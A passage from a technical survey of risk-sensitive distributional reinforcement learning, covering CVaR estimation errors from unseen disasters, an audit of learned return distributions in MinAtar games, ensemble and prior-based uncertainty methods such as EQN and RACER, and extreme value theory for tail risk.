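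$$\frac{\varepsilon\,(g-L)}{\alpha}$$

(If ordinary returns vary a little, the formula still holds approximately, with the critic's own $\alpha$-quantile in place of $g$.)

The numerator is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, so the error is the largest that this distance allows, as with the fast route's gap of 10.1 at the 1% level. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* (2019) relies on the same bound. Most errors in a learned distribution are well below the bound, because some of the misplaced probability lies outside the worst fraction or because errors in opposite directions cancel. Neither happens with an unsampled catastrophe, because all of the missing probability belongs at the very bottom of the distribution.

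An engineer who is worried about disasters might respond by lowering $\alpha$. The next table shows what happens on the fast route.

| Level $\alpha$ | True CVaR | CVaR from the critic | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the mean) | 9.899 | 10 | 0.101 |
| 5% | 7.98 | 10 | 2.02 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 0.1% | −91 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.01% | −1,000 | 10 | 1,010 |

The critic's CVaR is 10 at every level, so the agent always takes the fast route. The error grows as the level falls, and stops growing at 0.01%, where the true worst outcomes are all disasters.

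More caution also requires more evidence. Justifying the fast route takes 150,000 clean trips at the 1% level and about 1.5 million at the 0.1% level.

Guarantees for CVaR estimates also require more samples as the level $\alpha$ gets smaller. *A Wasserstein distance approach for concentration of empirical risk estimates* proves a bound for moderate errors in which the number of samples is multiplied by $\alpha^2$, so going from the 10% level to the 1% level takes a hundred times as many samples for the same guarantee. The bound's constants also depend on how heavy the tail is, which is hard to estimate from data that contain no bad outcomes.

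### How choosing between actions makes it worse

So far the critic has made one error about one route, but an agent that compares several actions tends to pick the one the critic overrates most.

A vehicle can take road A or road B. On both, an ordinary trip returns 10 and a disaster returns −1,000. The vehicle has driven A 50,000 times and had five disasters, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000. It has driven B only 100 times, and B's true rate is one in 1,000. The chance that it has had no disasters on B is $0.999^{100}$, or about 90%. In that case, a critic that reproduces the observed frequencies gives A a 1% CVaR of −0.1 and B a 1% CVaR of 10, although B's true CVaR is −91. An agent that maximizes the critic's CVaR then picks B, where disasters are ten times as likely, because it has driven there too rarely to have seen one.

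In the other 10% of cases, B's record contains at least one disaster in 100 trips. The critic then estimates the rate at 1% or more, at least ten times too high, and gives B a CVaR of −1,000. Averaged over all cases, the estimated rate is correct. But the agent takes B only when the record contains no disasters, so its estimates for the roads it takes are nearly always too favorable.

An agent that maximises the mean would also prefer B, by 10 to 9.899, but a small disadvantage of B would reverse that preference. If an ordinary trip on B returned 9 instead of 10, this agent would stay on A, which would be correct because B's true mean is about 8. The cautious agent would compare 9 with −0.1 and still pick B, so its caution would lead to a mistake that the other agent avoids. This happens because A's five disasters count a hundred times as heavily in the 1% CVaR as in the mean, while B's unobserved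 disasters affect neither.

An agent that keeps learning discovers the danger only by having the disaster, which takes 1,000 trips on B on average. Its estimated CVaR for B then drops to roughly −80, and it switches to the next road with no recorded disaster. With 20 roads like B, about 18 would start with no recorded disaster, and the agent would need about 18 disasters to learn that they are all dangerous. An agent that learns from a fixed set of records never corrects the error. Bootstrapping also spreads the error to earlier states, because their targets use the return distribution of the action that looks best.

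(A QR-DQN critic with 200 locations would leave out A's five disasters too, so both roads would have a CVaR of 10.)

Ensembles of critics are one attempt to show when an estimate rests on as few trips as B's.

### A 2026 audit of learned risks

Besides leaving out risks, as in the examples so far, a critic can predict risks that don't exist. In *When Can Learned Uncertainty Be Trusted?* (July 2026), Prasad compared the predictions of QR-DQN, C51 and IQN with what happened when the same situation was played repeatedly.

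Prasad trained 33 agents on Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. The games involve chance; for example, they replace one action in ten with a repeat of the previous one. A simulator can save a state and restart from it, so Prasad could estimate the true return distribution at any point.

To find predictions that would matter to a cautious agent, he took the two actions with the highest predicted means in each state and calculated

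$$\Delta = W_1 - |\mu_1 - \mu_2|$$

where $W_1$ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the two predicted distributions and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their means. If one action is at least as good at every quantile level, $\Delta$ is zero and caution makes no difference to the choice. If $\Delta$ is positive, each action is better at some levels, so there is a trade-off between them. For the true safe and fast routes, $\Delta$ is about $2.10 - 1.90 = 0.20$.

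The audit of each agent had four steps:

1. Let the agent play until it had visited 2,000 different states, and rank them by $\Delta$.
2. Pick 49 states from all parts of the ranking, with 14 of them from the top 2%.
3. Restart 2,000 times for each of the two actions in each state, and let the agent play on to the end of the game or for up to 1,000 steps.
4. Compare the $\Delta$ of the actual returns with the predicted one.

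Prasad counted a trade-off as refuted if the predicted $\Delta$ was larger than the restarts could plausibly produce, at 95% confidence. He counted it as confirmed if the actual $\Delta$ was larger than sampling noise would explain. The results for Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix follow in that order.

| Critic | Refuted, top 2% of states | Refuted, other states | Confirmed | Correlation of predicted and actual $\Delta$ |
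|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 84%, 84%, 66% | 20%, 15%, 5% | 0 of 735 | 0.02, −0.01, −0.04 |
| C51 | 81%, 95%, 57% | 10%, 16%, 5% | 0 of 441 | 0.02, 0.05, −0.11 |
| IQN | 64%, 79%, 40% | 7%, 7%, 8% | 0 of 441 | 0.08, −0.11, −0.08 |

Most of the strongest predicted trade-offs were false, and none were confirmed. The lower refutation rates further down the ranking are weak evidence of accuracy, because small predictions are hard to refute. Prasad therefore randomly shuffled QR-DQN's predictions among the audited states and repeated the test. At the top of the ranking, 81% of the shuffled predictions were refuted, compared with 79% of the real ones, so the critics did no better than chance at assigning their largest predicted risks to the right states.

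In a fifth of the top-ranked Breakout states, the player had already missed the ball and nothing could save the game. All 2,000 restarts ended with the same return, yet the critic predicted two wide distributions that crossed each other.

A faulty test could produce such a negative result, so Prasad built a game with known risks. In each of ten steps, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and a fair coin flip with the same average reward, and the screen shows the stakes. The same audit of QR-DQN confirmed the trade-off in 143 of 147 states, or 97%. The other four had zero stakes and so no risk. The correlation between predicted and actual $\Delta$ was 0.92, and choosing actions by the critic's CVaR gave the safer one at least 99% of the time. With much smaller stakes, the audit still confirmed at least 96% of the real risks. QR-DQN can therefore learn risks that are frequent and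 plainly visible.

Two earlier versions of the audit had given convincing but wrong answers. In the first, saving a state also saved the random number generator, so every restart played out the same way and there appeared to be no real risk. In the second, Prasad used only 200 restarts, so few that noise alone made two thirds of the predictions appear correct.

He then tried three repairs:

- Training QR-DQN to maximise the 25% CVaR left 88% to 98% of the top predictions refuted, with none confirmed.
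- Averaging an ensemble of five critics lowered the refutation rate, most clearly in Asterix, and led to eight confirmations in Breakout but none in the other two games.
- Rescaling the predicted risks to match the actual ones reduced the refutations only by shrinking the largest predictions to between 12% and 22% of their size, after which the critic no longer indicated any real trade-off.

Longer training didn't help either. The false risks were fully present after 500,000 steps and were larger after three million, even though the scores nearly doubled. Agents trained on the same game with different random seeds predicted different risks in the same state. Prasad suspects the cause is bootstrapping from a changing policy with a neural network, which all three methods do. The networks could fit the true distributions when he trained them directly on those distributions.

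To test whether a cautious agent should follow such a critic, Prasad looked at top-ranked states where the restarts showed a clear difference in 10% CVaR between the two actions. In Breakout, QR-DQN's CVaR picked the safer action 81% of the time, against 44% for taking the higher mean. In Seaquest it did so 34% of the time, against 63% for the mean, and in Asterix it did about as well as chance. These figures rest on about 30 states per game. C51 did worse than the mean in all three games. Prasad could not tell from a critic's output whether its CVaR would be reliable in a given game.

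The audit calls for some caution because Prasad is its only author and the games are small. He also tested one ready-made QR-DQN agent on each of two full-size Atari games. All 14 top predictions were false in Breakout, but only two of 14 could be refuted in Seaquest, where the predicted risks were tiny. He doesn't count this as an independent replication because those agents had learned in a version of the games without random repeats. The near-zero correlations are also weaker evidence against the critics than they look, because MinAtar seems to contain hardly any real trade-offs of this kind, and no critic's predictions can correlate with something that barely varies. The critics' predictions of large risks where there were none are stronger evidence.

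The audit concerns risks that are frequent or imaginary, so it would miss the disaster on the fast route. A critic trained on trips without a disaster predicts 10 for one route and 8 for the other, so its $\Delta$ is $2 - 2 = 0$ and the state ranks last. A critic that correctly predicted the disaster would usually do worse. Its $\Delta$ would be 0.20, but there is an 82% chance that 2,000 restarts on the fast route contain no disaster, and the audit would then count the correct prediction as refuted. A 95% chance of seeing even one disaster would require about 30,000 restarts, and the simulator's designers would need to have included the disaster.

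## From 2018: telling chance apart from ignorance with ensembles and priors

In the last section, a vehicle chose road B over road A because its 100 trips on B had included no disaster. Its critic's output did not reflect how few trips that was because, as the C51 and QR-DQN papers had warned, a return distribution describes chance in the environment, not uncertainty about the environment. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) notes that IQN also outputs the distribution that best fits the data, without estimating epistemic uncertainty.

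Researchers have since tried to measure ignorance separately from chance, mostly by training several critics and checking how far their predictions differ. This can work on a road that looks unfamiliar, but if the road is familiar and the disaster has not happened yet, the critics' predictions all match. A warning can then come only from a prior, an assumption made before seeing the data.

### Why the spread of returns is a poor measure of doubt

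In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) use a coin to explain the difference between chance and ignorance. If heads and tails come up equally often, a sensible belief about the probability of heads narrows around one half as the flips accumulate. A distributional critic predicts the result of a single flip, so it puts half its probability on heads and half on tails, and no amount of data will narrow that distribution.

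They also proved that confusing chance with ignorance can lead to arbitrarily bad decisions. Their proof uses Thompson sampling, a common way of exploring. For each action, the agent draws one plausible value from its beliefs about the action's mean reward, then takes the action with the highest draw. It therefore explores actions it is unsure about and stops exploring them once it is more certain of their mean rewards.

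Suppose action 1 pays 1 or 0 with equal chance, and action 2 always pays $1-\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½. The agent already knows this. Its beliefs about the two means are exactly ½ and $1-\epsilon$, so it takes action 2 every time. If it draws from the return distributions instead, action 1 comes out at 1 half the time and beats $1-\epsilon$. Each of those choices costs $\frac12-\epsilon$ on average, so after $T$ choices the expected loss is at least

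$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2}-\epsilon\right)T$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ that is 200 after 1,000 choices, and it keeps growing although the agent has nothing left to learn.

The opposite mistake can be just as harmful. Osband and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the mean is a poor substitute for the return distribution if the agent cares about risk. After millions of trips on the fast route, a vehicle's estimate of the mean return, 9.899, would be almost exact, but one trip in 10,000 would still end in disaster. A cautious agent therefore needs both the return distribution and a measure of its uncertainty about the mean.

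### Ensembles, and why they need a prior

An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. Often each network, or member, also gets its own random resample of the data. (Statisticians call this the bootstrap, which is unrelated to bootstrapping from a critic's own predictions.) The spread of the members' predictions serves as the measure of doubt.

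Resampling alone makes the choice between roads A and B worse. If each member stores exact frequencies in a table, the members' estimates for road A will vary. Its record contains five disasters in 50,000 trips, so one member's resample might have three and another's eight. Each disaster lowers the estimated 1% CVaR by about 2, which gives the estimates for A a standard deviation of about 4.5. Road B's record contains 100 returns of 10, and so does every resample of it. The members' estimates for B are therefore identical, even though B has far less data, and an agent that avoids disagreement between members will favor B even more.

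Osband and colleagues describe the same problem with the signs reversed. If an agent has only ever received a reward of zero, no ensemble trained on that record will predict a positive one. They show this with a curve-fitting example in which ten of eleven data points have the value 0 and the last, on the far right, has the value 5. The predictions of a resampled ensemble's members differ widely to the right of the data, but are all almost exactly zero to the left, where there is no data either.

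Their remedy is to give each member a second network with random weights that training never changes. Member $k$ predicts

$$Q_k(x,a) = f_k(x,a) + \beta\, p_k(x,a)$$

where $f_k$ is the trainable network, $p_k$ is the fixed one and $\beta$ sets how much the fixed one counts. Training adjusts $f_k$ until the sum fits the data. Where there are plenty of data, $f_k$ learns to cancel $p_k$ and the members agree. Elsewhere nothing forces $f_k$ to cancel it, so the members differ. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Osband and colleagues proved that a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, which is the belief that results from combining a prior with the data.

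They tested it on tasks where rewards are hard to find. In one, the agent must move right $N$ times in a row to collect a reward of 1, and it loses 0.01/$N$ on almost every move. Every other plan earns zero or less, and an agent moving at random needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts to find the reward. They tried $N$ up to 60, with ensembles of 20 members. Only the ensemble with fixed random networks worked when $N$ was large, and its learning time grew roughly as $N^3$. In a second task, swinging up a pole on a cart, it was the only method they compared that earned any positive reward. The others included a distributional method called D4PG.

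In these tasks, uncertainty leads the agent to explore. When an ensemble member predicts a high return in an unvisited place, the agent goes there to test the prediction. A vehicle designed to avoid accidents has to treat the same uncertainty as a reason to stay away.

Uncertainty about later states must also carry back to predictions for earlier ones. Suppose the vehicle has learned the road to the mountain pass well but has never crossed the pass. One ensemble member predicts a reward of 6 there and another predicts −50. If each bootstraps from its own predictions, they predict 10 and −46 at the start, so the disagreement is visible before the vehicle sets off. If both train on one shared target, their predictions at the start agree and hide the uncertainty about the pass. In Osband and colleagues' method, each member trains on its own targets.

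Dropout takes less compute than an ensemble. It switches off random parts of a single network and measures how much the prediction changes. Osband and colleagues proved that the resulting spread stays the same if one duplicates the entire dataset. The spread for a vehicle would therefore be the same after five identical clean trips as after 5,000.

### Splitting the variance in two

A critic that learns quantiles can report chance and doubt together. Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, start from many networks that all fit the data plausibly. Let $q_{k,i}$ be network $k$'s prediction for quantile $i$. They define

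$$\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[\text{Var}_k(q_{k,i})\big], \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}} = \text{Var}_i\big(\mathbb{E}_k[q_{k,i}]\big)$$

Ignorance is measured by how much the networks disagree about each quantile, averaged over the quantiles. Chance is measured by the spread of the quantile curve after averaging over the networks. The two add up to the total variance of all the predictions. The spread of a single network's quantiles would overstate chance, because ignorance scatters them too.

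Two networks are enough to estimate both parts of the uncertainty. The estimate of the epistemic part (doubt) is half the average squared difference between their matching quantiles, and the estimate of the aleatoric part (chance) is the covariance of those quantiles. If one network predicts quantiles of 4, 8 and 12 for an unfamiliar road and the other predicts 8, 12 and 16, the estimates are 8 for doubt and about 10.7 for chance. If both predict 10 at every quantile, as they would after 5,000 clean trips on the fast route, both estimates are zero.

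Clements and colleagues tested this on a grid of ten squares beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 10. The short route has a mean return of 4.8, but it runs along a ledge where wind blows the agent off with probability 5%. The detour always returns 4. Their agent subtracts a multiple of the aleatoric standard deviation from each action's mean return and uses the epistemic variance for Thompson sampling. Over 30 training runs, QR-DQN fell most often, partly because it explores with random moves. The cautious agent with the two-network estimates fell least often. A cautious agent that used the spread of a single network's quantiles took longer to find the detour and fell more often than the two-network agent.

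An agent that walks this ledge 100 times has a better than 99% chance of falling at least once, so its data soon include a fall. Doubt also doesn't protect the agent here, since it only makes the agent more willing to try an action. Both networks train on the same targets as the main critic, so, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge, the epistemic estimate covers only the next step and not the whole return. In the example of the uncrossed pass, the estimate would miss the danger from the start.

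### A truck at a junction with a blocked view

Hoel and colleagues combined the ideas. In their ensemble quantile network (EQN), each of ten members is an IQN critic plus a fixed random network scaled by $\beta = 300$. EQN measures chance by averaging the members' quantiles and taking the variance across quantile levels, and it measures ignorance by the variance between the members' means. If either exceeds a limit, a backup rule stops the vehicle before the junction, provided it can still brake in time.

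They tested this in a simulator with a 12-metre truck that must give way to cars at a junction where obstacles block the view. The truck earns 10 for getting across and loses 10 for a collision or a near miss. The simulated cars ignore the truck, which makes collisions more common and the agents easier to compare. Each agent trained for three million steps and then drove 1,000 new episodes. The table shows averages over five training runs and gives the limits as standard deviations.

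| Agent | Episodes with a collision | Average crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| IQN | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble of mean critics with random priors | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| EQN, no limits | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| EQN, limit of 1.5 on chance | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
| EQN, limit of 1.0 on chance | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| EQN, limits of 1.5 on chance and 1.0 on doubt | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

A stricter limit on chance removed the last collisions but made the truck wait much longer. Adding a limit on doubt also removed them, and added less than two seconds. Hoel and colleagues suspect that some of these collisions came from situations that were rare in training, so the ensemble members still disagreed about those situations.

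In a further test, the cars' top speed went up from 15 metres per second, the maximum in training, to as much as 25. As the cars got faster, collisions became considerably more common without a limit on doubt but hardly increased with a strict one, although the truck then ran out of time more often. In one episode, when a car approached at 23 metres per second, the truck controlled by the ensemble of mean critics drove out in front of it without the limit on doubt, but waited with the limit.

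This is good evidence that disagreement can reveal an unfamiliar situation. Each car's speed is an input to the network, so the members' predictions could change when a speed fell outside the training range. How much they disagree depends partly on $\beta$, which the engineer must match to the size of the rewards. If $\beta$ is too small, the members' predictions agree even on unfamiliar inputs, and if it is too large, it is hard to train the trainable networks to cancel the fixed ones. Training was also slower, taking 96 hours compared with 12 for DQN.

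### RACER and the CVaR of a mixture

An engineer can also skip the separate limits and compute CVaR from all the members at once. Stachowicz and Levine (2024), in *RACER*, trained an ensemble of categorical critics like C51, averaged their probabilities into one mixture distribution, and had the agent maximise the CVaR of that mixture. They proved that the mixture's CVaR is never higher than the average of the members' own CVaRs. With $Z_i$ for the members' distributions, $\hat Z$ for the mixture and $\mathcal{T}$ for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of a distribution,

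$$0 \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i \text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z_i) - \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat Z) \;\le\; \frac1N\sum_i W_1\big(\mathcal{T}\hat Z,\, \mathcal{T}Z_i\big)$$

The middle expression is the extra caution that comes from disagreement.

Suppose nine of ten ensemble members predict a return of 10 with certainty, and the tenth gives a 5% probability to −1,000 and otherwise predicts 10. The average of their 1% CVaRs is −91. The mixture gives −1,000 a probability of 0.5%, so its 1% CVaR is −495, and one member's prediction has a large influence. But if all ten predict 10 with certainty, both the average CVaR and the mixture's CVaR are 10, so using the mixture adds no caution.

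Members can even disagree about a disaster without adding any. If some of them give it a probability of zero and others 0.0004, both below the 1% level, CVaR falls in strict proportion to the probability and the two sides of the comparison come out equal. (Stachowicz and Levine give a counterexample of the same kind, though they found that their bound was fairly tight for random mixtures of normal curves.)

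RACER also trains the critics to predict a wide spread of returns for actions outside the current speed limit. It starts the car at low speeds and raises the limit as long as this improves the CVaR. In simulation, the agent maximised the 10% CVaR, and Stachowicz and Levine counted how often an off-road car rolled over during 250,000 steps of training, averaged over five runs.

| Agent | Rollovers, flat ground | Final speed (m/s) | Rollovers, bumpy ground | Final speed (m/s) |
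|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 |
| WCSAC | 253 | 2.33 | 445 | 3.85 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.1 | 165 | 4.60 |
| RACER without changing speed limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 |

Accounting for ignorance prevented about 40% of rollovers and did not make the car slower. Stachowicz and Levine also trained a real one-tenth-scale car on an outdoor course. RACER had two failures, neither above 2 metres per second, and reached 3.32 metres per second. SAC had four failures, two above 2 metres per second, and reached 2.92 metres per second. These counts are too small to be strong evidence, but they are consistent with the simulation results.

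In one simulated rollover, only one member of the ensemble gave the failure any noticeable probability. The mean prediction stayed high while the CVaR fell sharply. But RACER still rolled over 69 times on flat ground, and those rollovers became training data. Stachowicz and Levine don't claim to eliminate failures, and their method requires some range of actions that is initially safe. RACER also raises its speed limit when it has been avoiding failures. That is reasonable if small failures come before large ones, but the limit would keep rising if a hazard gave no earlier sign.

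### Known dangers in unfamiliar places

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, asked more narrowly whether an agent that has met a danger in training will avoid the same danger in a new place. They used grids of 25 squares with one goal and one square of lava. An ordinary DQN agent, trained on up to 1,000 grids, learned them thoroughly but still walked into the lava in some grids it had not seen.

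Averaging the predictions of nine separately trained DQN agents made this rarer. So did a "blocker", a classifier trained on past moves to recognise those that lead into lava. At test time the agent checked its top-ranked move with the blocker and went on to the next if the blocker predicted a catastrophe. In one grid, one of the nine agents acting alone would have stepped into the lava, but both the average and the blocker prevented it. The blocker sometimes rejected so many moves that the agent could not reach the goal.

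The results were weaker in CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps over lava to reach a coin. Combining five agents did not significantly reduce deaths. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference. In the grids, the agent dies one step after the bad move, but in CoinRun it lands in the lava several steps after jumping and cannot turn back in mid-air.

They then used the ensemble only to decide when to call for help. The alarm combined the mean of the five predictions with their standard deviation. For agents trained on ten levels, including the standard deviation made the alarm better at predicting a death one step ahead, though a warning that late is of limited use if the agent has already jumped toward the lava. The standard deviation helped less for deaths ten steps ahead and for agents trained on 25 levels.

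Even for unfamiliar inputs, disagreement is a useful signal but is not guaranteed to be reliable. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) point out in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* that no theorem ensures that an ensemble of limited size gives meaningful estimates for extreme inputs. They also found no explicit evidence that disagreement shrinks as it should when data accumulate. In Prasad's audit, an ensemble removed only some of the false risks.

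### A familiar road with a rare disaster

Inputs from the fast route look like the training data, unlike those from faster cars and new grids. Every member of the ensemble has trained on the 5,000 clean trips, and each trainable network has learned to cancel the output of its fixed random partner on that road. All the members therefore predict 10, and none of the three safeguards (the limit on doubt, the CVaR of the mixture and the alarm) signals a risk.

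The ensemble members in Hoel and colleagues' method could still differ a little at the very lowest quantile levels, because training has little influence there. But the size of the difference would depend on $\beta$ and the shape of the networks, and would be no larger for a dangerous road than for a harmless one. Their measure of doubt also averages over all levels, which would hide most of the difference.

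Exact Bayesian reasoning would not help if it started from the wrong model. Suppose returns from ordinary trips on the fast route have a standard deviation of 1, and the model assumes that all returns follow a normal distribution with that standard deviation. After 5,000 trips without a disaster, the uncertainty about the mean has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5000}$, or about 0.014. The true mean of 9.899 is about seven standard deviations below the estimate of 10. The model gives almost no probability to a mean that low, because it does not account for disasters and bases its uncertainty on how much ordinary trips vary.

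Whether an ensemble can warn of a disaster thus depends on the inputs that precede it. If rocks fall at the pass only after heavy rain, and the vehicle has a rain sensor but has never driven there in the rain, the first wet day is an unfamiliar input and the members' predictions may well differ. If rocks fall on days that look like any other, the input is familiar and produces no such disagreement.

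### What the prior has to supply

A Bayesian method can keep some probability on a disaster that has never happened if someone includes it in the model beforehand. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) describes the general approach, which starts with a prior over the environment's unknown transition probabilities and updates it with the recorded transitions. Each set of probabilities that is still plausible implies its own mean return, and the spread of those means shows how uncertain the mean return is.

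For the fast route there is one unknown, the probability of disaster. A convenient prior works like a record of imaginary trips, with $a$ disasters and $b$ ordinary trips. After $n$ real trips with $k$ disasters, the probability of a disaster on the next trip is

$$\frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

The uniform prior, which treats every disaster rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, corresponds to $a = b = 1$. After 5,000 clean trips it gives 1/5,002, or about 0.0002, twice the true probability. The 1% CVaR is then

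$$10 - \frac{1010}{0.01 \times 5002} \approx -10.2$$

and the cautious vehicle takes the safe route. The next table shows how much this owes to the choice of $a$ and $b$. The data are the same in every row, and the safe route's CVaR is 8.

| Imaginary disasters | Imaginary ordinary trips | Probability of disaster on the next trip | 1% CVaR | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0002 | −10.2 | Safe route |
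| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | −0.1 | Safe route |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00002 | 7.98 | Safe route, barely |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.000002 | 9.8 | Fast route |

The second row uses the Jeffreys prior, a common default, and matches the true values only by luck. After 500 clean trips, the same prior would have given a probability of 0.001, which is ten times too high.

More data would eventually resolve the question, but the amount needed also depends on the prior. With the uniform prior, the vehicle would need about 50,500 clean trips before it took the fast route, compared with about 500 for a prior of 0.01 imaginary disasters. The rule of three, which uses no prior, required about 150,000. Clean trips cannot show which prior was right until there are enough of them for a disaster to be likely.

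A strong enough prior corrects the choice between roads A and B. With the uniform prior, road B's 100 trips without a disaster give a disaster probability of 1/102 and a 1% CVaR of about −980. Road A's five disasters in 50,000 trips give −2.1, so the vehicle correctly takes A, whereas the resampled ensemble ranked B above A. With a prior of only 0.01 imaginary disasters, however, the figures are 0.0 for B and −0.1 for A, and the vehicle takes the more dangerous road again.

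The calculation for the fast route also assumed that the safe route really is safe. Suppose the vehicle has also driven the safe route 5,000 times, and the engineer applies the uniform prior to both routes, with a disaster equally bad on either. The safe route's CVaR falls to −12.2, below the fast route's −10.2, so the vehicle takes the fast route. Using the same prior for every road can favour roads with longer records, but it can't distinguish two equally well-travelled roads when only one has a cliff beside it, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

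The estimated risk also depends on how the engineer lists the possible outcomes. Luis and colleagues mention the Dirichlet prior, which extends the imaginary record to any number of outcomes. Suppose the engineer lists ten kinds of disaster, such as rockfall, brake failure and black ice, each with a return of −1,000, and gives each kind and the ordinary trip one imaginary occurrence. Although the road and the records are unchanged, the probability of some disaster on the next trip rises about tenfold, from 1/5,002 to 10/5,011, and the 1% CVaR drops from −10.2 to about −192.

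The prior also has to include the return from a disaster, which can't be learned from trips without one. If that return were −1,000,000 instead of −1,000, the uniform prior and a single kind of disaster would give a 1% CVaR of about −20,000.

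## From 2019: extrapolating the tail with extreme value theory

The priors in the last section had to come from an engineer. Extreme value theory estimates the far tail from the data instead. Statisticians use it in fields such as meteorology and finance, and since 2019 several groups have built it into reinforcement learning. The method fits a curve to the largest losses on record and uses it to estimate how likely larger ones are. This works only if the larger losses come from the same process as the recorded ones. The disaster on the fast route comes from a different process, so a curve fitted to ordinary trips does not account for it.

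Most of this work uses losses, which are returns with the sign reversed, so the worst outcomes are now in the upper tail.

### The generalised Pareto curve

The first step is to choose a high threshold $u$ and keep only the losses above it. The amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold is its excess. Balkema and de Haan in 1974 and Pickands in 1975 proved that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses follow one family of curves more and more closely as the threshold rises. This family is the generalised Pareto distribution. The probability that an excess is at most $y$ is

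$$G(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

or $1 - e^{-y/\sigma}$ if $\xi = 0$.

The scale $\sigma$ stretches the curve, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly large excesses become rare. Their probability falls exponentially when $\xi = 0$ and more slowly when $\xi$ is positive. With $\xi = 0.2$, for example, doubling an excess far out in the tail makes it only about 32 times less likely. If $\xi$ is negative, the largest possible loss is $u - \sigma/\xi$. If $\xi$ is 1 or more, the average excess is infinite and so is the CVaR.

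The theorem resembles the central limit theorem, which says that averages of samples from many different distributions approach a normal distribution. It requires that the largest of many losses, suitably shifted and rescaled, approach a limiting distribution as the number of losses grows. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) note in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* that all common continuous distributions meet this condition, including the uniform, normal and exponential.

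Let $\zeta$ be the share of losses above the threshold. The probability of a loss greater than $x$ is then $\zeta\,(1+\xi(x-u)/\sigma)^{-1/\xi}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha$ and solving for $x$ gives the value at risk, which is the loss that only a fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes exceed:

$$\text{VaR} = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right]$$

Excesses over this higher threshold follow the same kind of curve, with the same shape but a scale of $\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR} - u)$. The mean of a generalised Pareto curve is its scale divided by $1-\xi$, so

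$$\text{CVaR} = \text{VaR} + \frac{\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR} - u)}{1-\xi}$$

Suppose 5% of losses exceed a threshold of 5, and the fit gives $\sigma = 1$ and $\xi = 0.2$. For the worst 0.1% of outcomes (the 99.9% level in finance), $\zeta/\alpha$ is 50 and $50^{0.2}$ is about 2.19. The VaR is $5 + 5 \times 1.19$, or about 10.9, and the CVaR is $10.9 + 2.19/0.8$, or about 13.7.

Both figures depend heavily on the shape. The next table changes only $\xi$.

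| Shape $\xi$ | Largest possible loss | 99.9% VaR | 99.9% CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 10 | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 0 | None | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | None | 10.9 | 13.7 |
| 0.5 | None | 17.1 | 31.3 |
| 0.9 | None | 41.5 | 380 |

With 5,000 recorded losses, 250 would lie above the threshold, and standard large-sample formulas give an uncertainty in $\xi$ of about 0.15 in either direction. The resulting CVaR estimate has a standard error of about 1.7. Simply averaging the five largest losses gives a standard error of about 2.0, so at this level the curve reduces the error only a little.

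The curve is mainly useful at rarer levels. A sample of 5,000 losses contains, on average, only half an observation from the worst 0.01% of outcomes. An average of recorded losses can't exceed the largest one, which would typically be about 16, but the curve gives a CVaR of 21.7. That is roughly right if the losses really do come from such a curve, even if no loss that large has occurred.

### Fitting the curve to recorded losses

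Troop and colleagues applied the method to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between several options with unknown, random losses. Their agent looks for the option with the lowest 99.9% CVaR.

Fitting the curve first requires choosing a threshold. If it is too low, the excesses include ordinary losses that the curve does not describe, and if it is too high, too few excesses remain to fit. Analysts often choose the threshold by looking at plots, but an agent that updates its estimate thousands of times needs an automatic rule. Troop and colleagues tried 50 thresholds, from the 70% to the 99.9% quantile of the costs. At each one they tested whether the excesses were compatible with a generalised Pareto curve, and a stopping rule then picked the threshold. They discarded any fit with $\xi$ above 0.9, because the CVaR formula divides by $1-\xi$ and grows without bound as $\xi$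 approaches 1.

They first compared the method with plain averaging on 1,000 simulated runs of 5,000 costs each. For most of the distributions they tried, the curve gave larger errors than averaging early in a run and smaller ones later. The same happened when an agent chose between five options, making its first 1,000 choices at random. Extrapolation did worst when there was the least data, probably because early estimates of $\xi$ were poor. Each option's costs came from a single smooth distribution, with no second, rarer source of loss.

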